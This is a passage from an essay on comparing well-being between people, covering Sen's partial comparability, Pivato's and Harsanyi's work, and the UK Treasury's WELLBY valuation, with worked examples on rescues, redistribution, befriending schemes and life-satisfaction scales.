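Other philosophers question whether ignorance counts against a theory's truth. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world. Slater (2026), in *The Journal of Ethics*, considers two replies: that consequentialists can simply accept widespread ignorance, and that the argument does not affect "closed scenarios", which are described in a way that rules out massive hidden effects. If the last two people alive are trapped on a sinking ship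 and one can spare the other an hour of agony, nobody's birth depends on it, and a consequentialist can say without hesitation what is right. Slater doubts that many people will find either reply satisfying. The second does show, however, that the doctor lacks an answer because a long history will follow her act, and that the standard of well-being gives clear answers when no such history follows.

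The doctor cannot tell which choice will produce more total well-being over all time, and better measurement would not change that. Where the hidden effects are symmetrical, she can still tell which choice has the higher expected value, so her ignorance of the actual totals is no reason to hesitate. But her patient's effect on the population is not symmetrical. She must either judge all the expected effects by relying on a best guess about whether extra people make things better or worse, or set that question aside.

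She can be most sure of the narrower claim that saving the patient is much better for the patient, and for the family and friends who would have mourned her. Hospitals can check predictions of this kind against what happens to the people they treat, and revise them when they are wrong, but nobody will ever be able to check a prediction about the total effect on well-being.

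## Nero and the Romans: rough comparison between people

When two patients need the same hospital bed, their doctor must decide which of them would gain more from it. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no science could answer that question. We can see that Ann pays £50 for a concert ticket and Bob pays £20, but we can't see how much pleasure the concert gives either of them, and Ann may pay more only because she has more money. According to Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Robbins thought comparisons between people were "purely normative" and had no "scientific content". He still allowed that normative judgements have an important role in economics.

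An economist who refuses to compare different people's well-being can recommend only changes that help someone and harm nobody. The Pareto ordering, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, ranks options this way. It leaves most real choices unranked, because nearly every policy harms someone. Vaccination costs taxpayers money, and the end of slavery made slave owners poorer.

Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. If Nero enjoyed the fire at all, the Pareto ordering does not rank the fire as worse than an ordinary evening without one. Sen thought this absurd. Anyone who agrees with him is comparing gains and losses between people, but need not know exactly how many people's losses would equal Nero's gain.

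Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that earlier writers had considered only two extremes. Some, like Alfred Marshall, assumed that well-being was fully comparable between people, and others, like Robbins, that it was not comparable at all. Sen set out to describe what lies between them. (He published a one-page correction, *Interpersonal Comparison and Partial Comparability* (1972).)

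### Weights that nobody knows exactly

The gambles offered to Jane in her isolation chamber put her likes on a scale with a unit. Suppose everyone has a scale like hers. Ann's unit may be larger or smaller than Bob's, so nobody can simply add their gains together. Sen's construction deals with this in four steps:

1. Measure what each person gains or loses by moving from option y to option x, using that person's own scale.
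2. Give each person's unit a weight, which converts it into a standard unit, and add up the weighted gains and losses.
3. Since nobody knows the right weights, specify a set of weightings that might be right.
4. Count x as better than y if the total is positive for every weighting in the set.

Let g₁ be the first person's gain in moving from y to x (negative for a loss) and w₁ the weight of her unit, and so on for n people. Then x is better than y if w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ is positive for every admissible list of weights. If the total is positive for some lists and negative for others, x and y are unranked.

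Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all the weights doubles every total and changes no result. We also don't need to know how well off a person is to begin with, because adding ten points to everything on Ann's scale would leave her gain from the concert the same.

How many pairs of options this method can rank depends on how large the set is. If the set includes every list of positive weights, x is better than y only when nobody loses, because a large enough weight on any loser would make the total negative. This is the Pareto ordering again. Removing weightings may add rankings but never loses one, because an option that wins for every weighting in a set also wins for every weighting in a smaller set inside it. When a single weighting is left, the method ranks every pair, which gives the full utilitarian ordering. Sen's partial comparability covers the cases between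 these two.

Narrowing the set of weights helps only if the true weights stay in it. Someone who excluded them would rank more pairs but get some wrong.

### A rescue and a reform

Suppose each person's unit is worth somewhere between 1/k and k standard units. If k is 1, the comparison is exact. If k is 3, one person's unit might be worth a third of a standard unit and another's might be worth three, a ninefold difference.

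Suppose a change brings some people gains of G and others losses of L, each added up in people's own units. The total is lowest if every gainer's unit has the smallest possible weight, 1/k, and every loser's has the largest, k. It is then G/k − kL, which is positive only if G/L is greater than k². By the same reasoning, the change is certainly bad only if G/L is less than 1/k². Between those limits, the sign of the total depends on weights that nobody knows.

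Suppose k is 3 and rescuers can save 100 trapped miners, each of whom gains 30 units, while 1,000 taxpayers each lose a tenth of a unit. Gains are 3,000 and losses 100, a ratio of 30. Even under the least favourable weights, the rescue produces gains of 1,000 standard units and losses of only 300. Now suppose a reform of the bus timetable produces gains of 200 and losses of 100, a ratio of 2. Under the least favourable weights, the gains are 67 and the losses 300. Under the most favourable, the gains are 600 and the losses 33. So the reform is neither better nor worse than the existing timetable.

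| k | Ratio of gains to losses required | Rescue (ratio 30) | Reform (ratio 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1 | better | better |
| 1.4 | more than 1.96 | better | better |
| 2 | more than 4 | better | unranked |
| 3 | more than 9 | better | unranked |
| 5 | more than 25 | better | unranked |
| 6 | more than 36 | unranked | unranked |

Given two options, one can also ask how rough the comparison between people can be before the ranking fails. Blackorby's *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (1975) describes, for a related procedure, the least comparison between people that is enough to rank two given states of society. In the example here, the limit on k is the square root of the ratio, about 5.5 for the rescue and 1.4 for the reform. Suppose Nero gained 100 units from the fire and half a million other Romans lost one each. The ratio of losses to gains is 5,000,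 so k can be as high as 70. Even if each of Nero's units were worth 70 standard units and everyone else's a seventieth, the fire would still do more harm than good.

The k² rule is very cautious because it allows for the possibility that everyone who gains has a small unit and everyone who loses has a large one, which would be a strange coincidence in a big population. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) shows that very noisy information about individuals can often give an accurate estimate of total well-being if the population is large enough and has certain statistical regularities. For example, suppose that the bus reform gives each gainer two units and takes one from each loser, and that there are as many gainers as losers. Suppose also that each person's unit is a separate random draw between a third and three, spread evenly in proportional terms. With one gainer and one loser,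 the chance that the reform does more good than harm is about 77 per cent. With ten of each it is about 99 per cent, and with a hundred of each it is nearly 100 per cent.

This works only if the errors are unrelated to who gains. If the gainers are mostly old and the losers mostly young, and the old tend to have smaller units (or use survey scales differently), all the weights on one side may be wrong in the same direction. Including more people will not correct this. Anyone who suspects such an error has to go back to something like the k² rule for the two groups.

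### Dividing money between Juan and Sue

Marcus Pivato, a mathematician, has done much of the later work on approximate comparison. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (2011), he applies it to redistribution. In his example, Juan has $128 and Sue has $2,047. Each doubling of a person's money brings that person the same benefit, but the planner can compare Juan's benefits with Sue's only to within a factor of two (a k of about 1.41).

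The government taxes Sue $1,023, wastes $638 of it and gives Juan the remaining $385. Sue drops to $1,024, so she loses slightly less than one doubling. Juan rises to $513, so he gains slightly more than two doublings. His gain is just over twice her loss, so the transfer is an improvement even though the government wastes most of the money.

Pivato's figures only just pass the test, and if k were 3, the same transfer would be unranked. But they show that someone can defend a wasteful redistribution without claiming to know exactly how much money matters to each person.

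A planner may also want to know which division is best. Suppose nothing is wasted and she can divide the full $2,175 however she likes. An option is undominated if no other available option is better. In *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2010), Pivato considers two people bargaining over options where neither can gain unless the other loses. He shows that an option is undominated if the rate at which it trades one person's well-being for the other's falls within the limits of comparison. For Juan and Sue, neither may have more than k² times as much money as the other.

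| k | What Juan may receive | Share of all possible divisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,087.50 | one division |
| 1.1 | $984 to $1,191 | 10% |
| 1.41 | $725 to $1,450 | 33% |
| 2 | $435 to $1,740 | 60% |
| 3 | $217.50 to $1,957.50 | 80% |
| no limit | anything | 100% |

Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, concludes that even very weak assumptions about comparability can leave only "relatively small subsets" of the options that pass the Pareto test. Their size depends heavily on the case. Suppose two patients share a supply of medicine. Half of it will cure either patient, and any more brings only slight extra comfort. Moving a dose from one patient to the other from an equal split gives up a cure for a little comfort, so the equal split is the only undominated option even when k is large. For Juan and Sue, with k at 3, weak assumptions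 rule out only the most unequal fifth of the possible divisions, but that fifth includes the division they started with, in which Sue had 16 times as much as Juan.

### Where the limits come from

These calculations take k as given. Sen's construction starts from a set of admissible weightings, and a critic can fairly ask why k should be 3 rather than 300.

Some comparisons between people are easy on any theory of well-being. In Pivato's example, Zara is comfortable, healthy and safe, as are her family and friends, while Juan and his loved ones are suffering in a concentration camp or dying of haemorrhagic fever. Pivato thinks such crude comparisons are enough to decide whether to tax the fabulously rich for the benefit of the abject poor, or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

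Pivato also points out that people routinely compare their past and future selves. A woman who judges that she enjoys playing the piano more than she did as a teenager is comparing two minds with different tastes and beliefs. Someone deciding whether to have psychotherapy or take an addictive drug is choosing which of several different people to become. If we can make these comparisons, he argues, we can plausibly make some comparisons with other people too. But the woman can use her memory to compare herself with her teenage self, which she can't do with her neighbour. The argument is a good answer to the view that comparing different minds makes no sense, but we can learn little from it about how accurately she can compare herself with her neighbour.

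Another possibility is to ask a jury. Each juror ranks the lives of different people from best to worst, and the planner accepts a comparison only if all the jurors agree on it. A two-thirds majority would not be enough, because majority rankings can be circular. Suppose one juror ranks three lives A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two think A is better than B, two think B is better than C, and two think C is better than A. Unanimity prevents this, but it lets a single eccentric juror who thinks Nero's pleasures were immensely important block the obvious answer about Rome.

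We can sometimes compare two people's gains without putting a number on either. Pivato borrows an example from the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined having a spare ticket to a Chopin concert. Isolde is a pianist who has complained for months that she couldn't get one. Jack doesn't like classical music but would rather go out than stay at home. They are otherwise about equally well off. Isolde would be happier with the ticket than Jack would be with it, and more miserable without it than he would be without it, so she would gain more from it.

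One can extend this to a whole population by pairing each loser with a different winner who clearly gains more than the loser loses. But this is impossible when losers outnumber winners. If a wealthy 51 per cent each gave up a pittance and a destitute 49 per cent each gained a fortune, pairing could not justify the change, although Sen's weights could, provided that k was not too large.

### Harsanyi's case for exact comparison

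Harsanyi believed that exact comparisons were possible in principle. In 1953 he proposed imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in a society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. To choose between two societies, she has to decide whether she would rather be Isolde at the concert or Jack at home, and what odds she would accept in a gamble between the two. If her choices among such gambles are consistent in the way expected-utility theory requires, they put everyone's lives on one scale, and she ranks societies by their average on it.

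Two observers might still disagree. Harsanyi answered that people's tastes have causes, and that anyone with Nero's genes, upbringing and experiences would react to the fire as Nero did. Someone who knew all the relevant psychological laws could therefore work out how much Nero enjoyed the fire, and any disagreement between observers would come from ignorance. If this is right, Robbins was wrong, and comparisons between people are as factual as anything else in psychology.

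The philosopher John Broome objected that knowing what causes a preference does not give anyone a preference between the causes. An observer could understand why Nero loved spectacle and Seneca loved philosophy and still not know which of them she would rather be. Adler, in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, drops the assumption that all observers would agree. He replaces the empathy that Harsanyi relied on with sympathy, meaning care and concern for the person, and allows different sympathetic spectators to have different preferences between lives. His account is less tidy than Harsanyi's but more believable, and it again produces a set of possible comparisons, like Sen's.

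Harsanyi's better-known argument is a theorem he published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences among gambles, and the planner's, satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory. Suppose also that if everyone thinks one gamble is at least as good as another, so does the planner. Then the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, even though Harsanyi did not assume that well-being should be added up.

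Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. In the risky-choice paper, Pivato observes that it shows only that the planner acts as if she used some set of weights, which might change if people's preferences were different. So the theorem supports the second step of Sen's construction, adding up weighted gains, but does not help with the third, saying which weights are admissible.

Sen also questioned whether the things being added are amounts of well-being. Gambles can mislead us about Juan's and Sue's well-being for the same reason they can about Jane's. Juan may enjoy the thrill of gambling, while Sue has anxiety attacks. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that "utility" is ambiguous in economics, which makes this problem easy to miss.

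Pivato replies that Sue could appoint a delegate who wants exactly what she wants but is indifferent to risk. The delegate's choices between gambles would then reveal Sue's well-being without being affected by her anxiety. But to know how the delegate would choose, somebody must already know how much better one outcome is for Sue than another, which is what the gambles were meant to reveal.

### Is the question meaningless?

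Some economists went further than Robbins. Paul Samuelson thought an assumption was meaningless if it placed no restriction on the data. Kenneth Arrow treated a person's ranking of the options as a complete description of her tastes in welfare economics. On this view, once we know how each person ranks the options, there is nothing left to compare.

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, replies with a story about five kindergarten children and two options. Four prefer x and one prefers y, so he leans towards x. Then he learns that x gives each of the four 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, and that the fifth child has a fatal illness that will be treated only under y. He now wants y, although no child's ranking has changed.

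Pearce anticipates the objection that he has learned something about the options but nothing about the children. In another version, the four say they guess x would be better and ask to go back to playing, while x would plunge the fifth into a crisis from which she would probably never recover. The rankings are the same as before, and he again leans towards y. He treats a person's ranking as a clue to what each option would be like for her, and thinks that social choice is mostly a matter of intelligent guessing. This seems the right answer to the charge that comparisons between people are meaningless. Pearce notes that, by Samuelson's standard, it would also be meaningless to ask whether another person has any feelings.

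Refusing to compare people also severely limits how we can rank options for a group. Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy four modest conditions if it uses only people's own rankings. The rule must work whatever people prefer, rank one option above another if everyone prefers it, rank any two options using only how people rank those two, and not make one person a dictator. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) recounts Sen's proof that adding information about how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not avoid this result unless we can compare those strengths between people.

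In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman raised a more specific difficulty for preference theorists. He argued that, on their view, the natural way to compare two people is to score the best possibility in each person's ranking as one and the worst as zero, then compare how high each person scores. But he doubted that these scores matter morally. A prince who wants to rule the world may be further from the top of his scale than a labourer who wants only a dry bed, yet few would conclude that the prince has the stronger claim to help.

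Hausman's argument counts against the preference theory more than against comparing people's well-being. A hedonist or an objective list theorist can accept it and still compare people by other means. Even with his zero-to-one scores, the answer about Rome is the same. Nero can gain at most one point from the fire, so the other Romans' losses outweigh his gain if they total more than one point.

Adding one person's well-being figures to another's may also look arbitrary, because we could double all the figures on one person's scale without changing what they represent. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, answers that how good something is for you is not a number, any more than your height is. Two people can be equally tall even if nobody has invented the metre. He therefore replaces the numbers with the degrees of goodness they stand for. Well-being is then comparable between people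 if the same degrees apply to all of them.

This allows Nebel to make a distinction that the standard theory cannot. If every figure on everyone's scale doubles, everyone may be twice as well off, or somebody may have halved the unit. The figures are the same in both cases, but the degrees of goodness differ. So we can't infer from arbitrary units that people are incomparable. Nebel doesn't assume that people are comparable, however, and a sceptic can accept Nebel's framework and still doubt that Nero and a shopkeeper share any degrees of goodness.

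### One best option, or several

In his 2009 paper, Pivato describes two ways to understand an unranked pair. There may be a fact about which person is better off that we do not know, or there may be no such fact. He compares this with asking which of two distant events happened first. In classical physics, one of them did unless they were simultaneous, even if nobody can measure the times accurately enough to tell. In special relativity, for some pairs of events there is no fact about which came first.

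If the problem is that the planner doesn't know the right weighting, she can give each possible weighting a probability and maximise the expected total. Pivato proves in the risky-choice paper that a planner who meets certain conditions of consistency and impartiality must rank options by adding up everyone's expected well-being. Each option then has a single number again. But this method requires the right probabilities, and the planner may have little more basis for them than Greaves's donor had for her best guess about the effects of a larger population.

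The choice of unit can also affect the answer. Suppose the planner thinks that one of Sue's units is equally likely to be worth a third of one of Juan's or three of his. Sue's unit then has an expected value of 1.67 of Juan's units, so the planner should give Sue $1,359 of the $2,175 and Juan $816. But Juan's unit also has an expected value of 1.67 of Sue's units, so using her units reverses the two amounts. Pivato's theorem avoids this contradiction by assuming a common scale, which the planner lacks.

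If there is no fact about whose unit is larger, probabilities don't help the planner, because she has nothing to be uncertain about. She has to choose among the undominated divisions on some other basis, such as fairness, a vote or a coin toss. People may also disagree about how much priority the worst off should have, even when they agree on how well off everyone is. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) therefore use a set of evaluation functions instead of one, and argue that the resulting partial ranking can still lead to practical solutions in a pandemic or in environmental policy.

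A planner making a single choice can still rule out every option that is clearly worse than some alternative and pick any that is left. She has to be more careful over a series of choices. Suppose Juan and Sue have $1,000 each, and the planner considers giving Juan $500 and Sue $1,500 instead. With k at 3, the two divisions are unranked, so she may make the change. She may then replace the new division with $950 each, because those two are also unranked. Juan and Sue are now both worse off than when she started. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already passed up.

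A system that maximises needs one number for every option, so somebody has to choose how to weight different people's well-being. One common method is to measure it in money and count a dollar as worth the same to everyone, but this favours the rich, to whom a dollar usually matters less. Another is to combine proxies such as health and income into an index, but somebody must then weight the proxies and explain why the same index suits people with very different aims. Treating one unit on each person's scale as equal is also a choice of weights, though it doesn't look like one.

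If k is 3, the evidence about Juan and Sue rules out giving Juan less than $217.50 or more than $1,957.50. A system that weighted their units equally would give him $1,087.50, and one that counted his units three times as heavily as Sue's would give him $1,631.25. Both answers are exact to the cent, but the evidence doesn't support either over the other. Some proposed machine designs instead leave some options unranked.

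## A point of life satisfaction in UK government appraisal

Since 2021 British officials have had a monetary value for one point of life satisfaction, and they use the same value no matter who gains the point. In Sen's terms, they give everybody's unit the same weight.

The points come from a survey question that the Office for National Statistics has asked since 2011: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY (one point for one person for one year) at £13,000 in 2019 prices. Officials can also try £10,000 and £16,000 to see how much a result depends on the figure.

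Officials then multiply the value of a point by the size of the gain and how long it lasts. If a policy raises people's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, it is worth £2,600 per person per year, with a range of £2,000 to £3,200. The same gain lasting six months is worth half the one-year amount. Where officials already have an agreed method or a good market price, they should use that instead, so they need the WELLBY mainly for things nobody sells, such as relief from loneliness.

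### Where £10,000 and £16,000 come from

Treasury analysts derived the low value from the government's price for a QALY, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. They had to decide how many points of life satisfaction separate full health from a state as bad as death. People with no health problems score about 8 on average. The analysts assumed a score of 1 for a state as bad as death, though a small British study had put it at about 2. Dividing £70,158 by the seven-point difference gives £10,023 per point. A score of 2 would have given £11,693, and a score of 0, £8,770.

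The high value comes from the link between life satisfaction and income. The economist Daniel Fujiwara found that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so a 1 per cent rise in income adds about the same amount for rich and poor, about 0.0196 points on the 0 to 10 scale. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, 1 per cent is £306.73, and dividing that by 0.0196 gives £15,649 a point.

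Fujiwara used a scale from 1 to 7. To convert his result to a scale with 11 possible answers, the analysts multiplied it by 11/7, the ratio of the numbers of answers. They could instead have matched the ends of the two scales. Seven answers have six steps between them and eleven have ten, so the multiplier would have been 10/6 and the price about £14,700.

The central value of £13,000 is the midpoint of the two results after rounding. The range is therefore not a margin of error in the statistical sense. It shows how far two methods disagree, and leaves out most of the doubt within each. (Another study, which looked at income changes large enough for people to notice, gave £10,246, close to the low value.)

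A fixed price per point also suits small changes better than large ones. Under the income method, someone with an income of £30,673 would pay only about £12,300 to gain one point, because each pound matters more to her as her income falls. She would need about £20,400 to compensate her for losing one. HM Treasury suggests testing the result with a formula of this kind when a policy changes life satisfaction by more than about half a point.

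### A befriending scheme

Suppose a council is considering a befriending scheme for 200 lonely people. It would cost £360,000, and earlier evidence suggests it would raise their life satisfaction by 0.3 points for six months. That makes 200 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 30 WELLBYs. The table gives the scheme's value for this estimate and two others.

| Average gain | WELLBYs | Value at £10,000 | Value at £13,000 | Value at £16,000 |
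|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 20 | £200,000 | £260,000 | £320,000 |
| 0.3 points | 30 | £300,000 | £390,000 | £480,000 |
| 0.4 points | 40 | £400,000 | £520,000 | £640,000 |

With a gain of 0.3 points, the scheme is worth more than it costs at the central and high prices but not at the low one. It breaks even at £12,000 per WELLBY. If the scheme had cost less than £300,000 or more than £480,000, the choice of price within the range would not have changed the result.

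An error of 0.1 points in the estimated gain affects the result more than the choice of value within the Treasury's range for a point of life satisfaction. The scheme fails at every value in that range if the gain is 0.2 points, and passes at every value if it is 0.4.

A tenth of a point is also hard to detect. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the council runs a trial with 200 people in the scheme and 200 outside it. If it finds a gain of 0.3 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, which is consistent with every verdict in the table. The council would need about 3,100 people in each group to narrow the margin to a tenth of a point either way. HM Treasury accordingly advises officials to place almost no confidence in very small trials of fairly trivial interventions when the measure has a lot of error.

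Choosing between two schemes can be easier than deciding whether either is worth the money. In one of the Treasury's illustrations, a programme for patients in deprived areas costs £2,000 per person and produces a WELLBY for about £3,200. A group programme costs £550 per person and produces a WELLBY for £1,000. The group programme is better value however much a WELLBY is worth. This would still be true if the evaluators had overstated its effect threefold.

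### What the answers track

These calculations assume that the answers measure well-being, at least roughly, and there is decent evidence that they measure something of the kind. In British data, life satisfaction averages more than 8 among people who report very good health and about 5 among people who report very bad health. Unemployed people score about half a point lower than people in work, even after researchers allow for the lost income.

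*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025), a review of the economic literature, notes that reported well-being falls after physical violence, entry into poverty or exposure to the Chernobyl disaster. Answers to similar questions also predict behaviour. People who report less satisfaction with a job or a home are more likely to leave it later.

Researchers have also asked the same people twice to see how much their answers vary. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, cite a finding that the errors are about the same size all along the scale, and they take this as a sign that the points are equally spaced. This is fairly weak evidence, because people could be equally unsure between 2 and 3 and between 8 and 9 even if one of those steps were a much bigger change in their lives. Layard and Oparina also point out that answers on a continuous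 line resemble answers on the numbered scale.

A study for the water company Anglian Water estimated how much flooding lowers customers' life satisfaction. HM Treasury compared the resulting costs with how much people said in surveys they would pay to reduce the risk of a flood.

| Type of flood | Cost per property, from life satisfaction at £13,000 per WELLBY | Cost per property, from willingness to pay |
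|---|---|---|
| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Water inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 |

Both methods put the three kinds of flood in the same order, but the life-satisfaction figures are 28 to 127 per cent higher. HM Treasury suggests this may be because one method is based on floods that happened and the other on imaginary ones. A water company could rely on these figures to decide which kind of flood to prevent first, but would be much less sure how much to spend.

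### Stretching the scale

In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more radical objection. An answer of 7 shows that someone is more satisfied than if she had answered 6, but not by how much. If the numbers give only an order, we can replace them with any others that keep the same order, and the averages may change.

If everyone in one group answers 5, while in another half answer 2 and half answer 7, the first group has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Squaring every answer keeps the answers in the same order but makes the second group look happier, with an average of (4 + 49)/2 = 26.5 against 25.

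If the second group's answers changed to match the first's, half of its people would rise three steps, from 2 to 5, and the other half would fall two steps, from 7 to 5. The gains outweigh the losses if every step counts equally, but the losses outweigh the gains if each step between 5 and 7 is worth more than one and a half times as much as each step between 2 and 5.

Some comparisons hold however the scale is stretched. If half of the second group answered 2 and half answered 4, everyone in it would be below everyone in the first group, and no stretching could reverse the result. The test is to split the answers at each point on the scale in turn and see which group has more people above the split. If one group is ahead at one or more splits and behind at none, stretching cannot reverse its lead. Bond and Lang argued that stretching could reverse almost every published finding about happiness.

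### How far people bend the scale

Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) argued in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* that most findings would reverse only if respondents used the scale very unevenly, and that people seem to use it almost evenly. In a long-running German household survey, Kaiser and Vendrik found reversals impossible or implausible for a wide range of personal characteristics.

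Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur then measured the bend. They score it from 0, when all the steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole scale. The score is the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by its largest possible value.

In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 549 people in Britain and 578 in the United States to answer the life-satisfaction question, and then to arrange sliders along a line to show how far apart they had meant the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions, so that nobody could give evenly spaced answers just by leaving them alone. The average bend was 0.17 among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks. About 36 per cent said they had meant the steps to be equal, and few had a score above 0.5. Other methods, including one that asked people directly about the size of each step, gave averages from 0.12 to 0.24.

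On this measure, squaring a 0 to 10 scale produces a bend of 0.19, which is hardly more than the average respondent's. The example with the two groups is therefore not unusual. A bend of only 0.05 is enough to reverse its result, with the lower three steps worth about 0.82 points each and the upper two about 1.22. The original difference in averages was small, and the groups overlapped.

To find out how many real results are like this, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 73 papers from leading economics journals, with 28,522 estimates of how life satisfaction varies with things such as income, marriage or a change in the law. Stretching the scale in some way could reverse the direction of about 60 per cent of these estimates. Stretching it by a plausible amount, a bend of up to 0.20, could reverse about 25 per cent.

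Even this overstates the danger to the main findings. Four in five of the estimates were for background variables and never appeared in the papers. Plausible bends reversed almost none of the estimates that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level and on which the papers based their conclusions. This seems to me a decisive reply to the claim that nothing in this research can be trusted.

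Effect sizes held up much less well. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the amount of income needed to make up for being unemployed could vary a great deal, even with plausible bends in the response scale. This matters more to HM Treasury than to most researchers, because officials need effect sizes. The £16,000 figure is itself an exchange rate between income and life satisfaction.

A bend in the scale can change whether the befriending scheme passes. On the squared scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, a step from 3 to 4 is worth 0.7 of a point and one from 8 to 9 is worth 1.7. If the lonely people in the scheme start at around 3, its 30 WELLBYs become about 21 at most. At an unchanged £16,000 each, these are worth £336,000, and the scheme fails across the whole range.

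But nobody has shown that people bend the scale in that direction. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people differ in where they put the larger steps, with no strong pattern by age, sex or income. If so, many of the bends should cancel out in the average for a large group.

### When two people both answer 7

Even if a scale has equal steps for each person, the same score could mean different things for different people. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* discusses how confident we should be that two people who both rate their happiness at 7 out of 10 are equally happy.

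Always answering a point too low doesn't affect the result, because officials count only changes. But suppose Ann uses only the middle half of the scale. She reports a one-point change where Bob would report two, so officials count half of her gain. As with the bus reform, a large group evens this out only if the habit is unrelated to who gains from the policy.

Daniel Benjamin and colleagues studied stretched and compressed scales in a 2023 paper, and Kaiser and Lepinteur cite the results as evidence that people use scales in the same way from one subject to another. If so, researchers could learn how someone uses a scale by asking a question whose answer they can check. Kaiser and Lepinteur did something similar to measure bends, asking people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then to give their height.

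Some habits of answering seem to vary with people's circumstances. *The econometrics of happiness* (2018) describes how people who are less comfortable with numbers simplify the scale by using fewer of the possible answers. These people tend to have less education, so the habit distorts estimates of how education and income affect life satisfaction. If it makes the effect of income look too small, the Treasury's high value is an overestimate. An income effect 10 per cent larger would reduce that value from £15,649 to about £14,200.

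### Points at the bottom and the top

Even on a perfect scale, someone might think a one-point gain matters more for a person at 2 than for a person at 9. Officials who value each point at £13,000 treat the two gains as equal. But when a policy brings cash to a group with half the national median income, they may count each pound as £2.46.

Layard and Oparina asked the public about life satisfaction directly. In August 2025 they surveyed 2,068 British adults, fixed the value of helping someone move from 2 to 3 at 100, and asked for the value of each higher step. The median answers were:

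| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

These weights can change a decision. Suppose one option moves 100 people from 3 to 4 for a year and another moves 150 people from 8 to 9. The second produces more WELLBYs, 150 against 100. With the public's weights, the first scores higher, 8,300 against 7,500.

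Officials should be slow to adopt these particular figures. A fifth of the respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and on average this group gave no extra weight to people at the bottom. Among those who understood the task better, the extra weight was larger than in the sample as a whole. Another team offered 300 people gambles between levels of life satisfaction and got very different results. If a rise from 2 to 4 is worth 100, they valued a rise from 8 to 10 at between 2 and 12, depending on how they combined the answers, while Layard and Oparina valued it at more than 50.

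There is also some doubt about what people were weighing. Layard and Oparina told respondents to use their own understanding of what each level represents. Someone who valued the lowest step twice as much as the highest may have wanted to help unhappy people first. She may also have thought the lowest step was a bigger improvement, in which case her answer is evidence of an uneven scale.

### A shortlist and someone to decide

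Officials therefore multiply a price that has a wide range by an effect that is hard to measure, on a scale whose steps may be unequal. This is tolerable because of how they use the result.

The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) sets out a procedure for departments to follow when appraising public spending, and wellbeing valuation is one part of it. Officials first decide what a proposal is meant to achieve. They draw up a long list of ways to achieve it, discard those that would fail, and compare the costs and benefits of a shortlist. They must keep the option of carrying on as before, as a benchmark. Then they recommend one option, and a minister or another decision maker accepts or rejects it.

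They also have to vary the assumptions they are least sure about, and work out the "switching value" at which an option stops being worth the money. For the befriending scheme, this is £12,000 per WELLBY. Since that falls within the range of £10,000 to £16,000, a decision maker can see that the case is close and look for other reasons, such as whether the scheme might also relieve the members' families, who were not surveyed.

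The price of a WELLBY has not changed. For its current value, the February 2026 edition of the Green Book refers officials to the separate guidance on well-being, which is still the 2021 document. On 23 June 2026, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), a member of parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. She replied that the new Green Book "reaffirms the importance of considering wellbeing" and offered a meeting with a minister, but did not promise an update.

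Officials adjust the £13,000 for inflation and growth in national income per head. For example, if prices had risen by 25 per cent and real income per head by 2 per cent since 2019, they would use about £16,700. The adjustment updates the figure but does not correct any error in the original calculation.

The government has changed its advice on another number, the benefit-cost ratio. This is the value of all the benefits that officials can express in money, divided by the costs. For the befriending scheme it is 1.08 at the central price, and runs from 0.83 to 1.33 across the range. A review in 2020 found that decisions relied heavily on these ratios. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) reports that people in local government and elsewhere said this was still true, and complained about thresholds of 1.0 or 2.0 that a project had to reach to get funding.

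They said that a threshold becomes "a target to hit", and that people preparing a proposal then spend their time finding more benefits they can put a price on and neglect those they can't. These are complaints rather than measured effects, and some came from people who felt their areas had lost out. The review found no conclusive evidence that the method itself favours particular regions. But a threshold of 1.0 clearly gives the council an incentive to look for a study that puts the gain from befriending at 0.4 points instead of 0.3.

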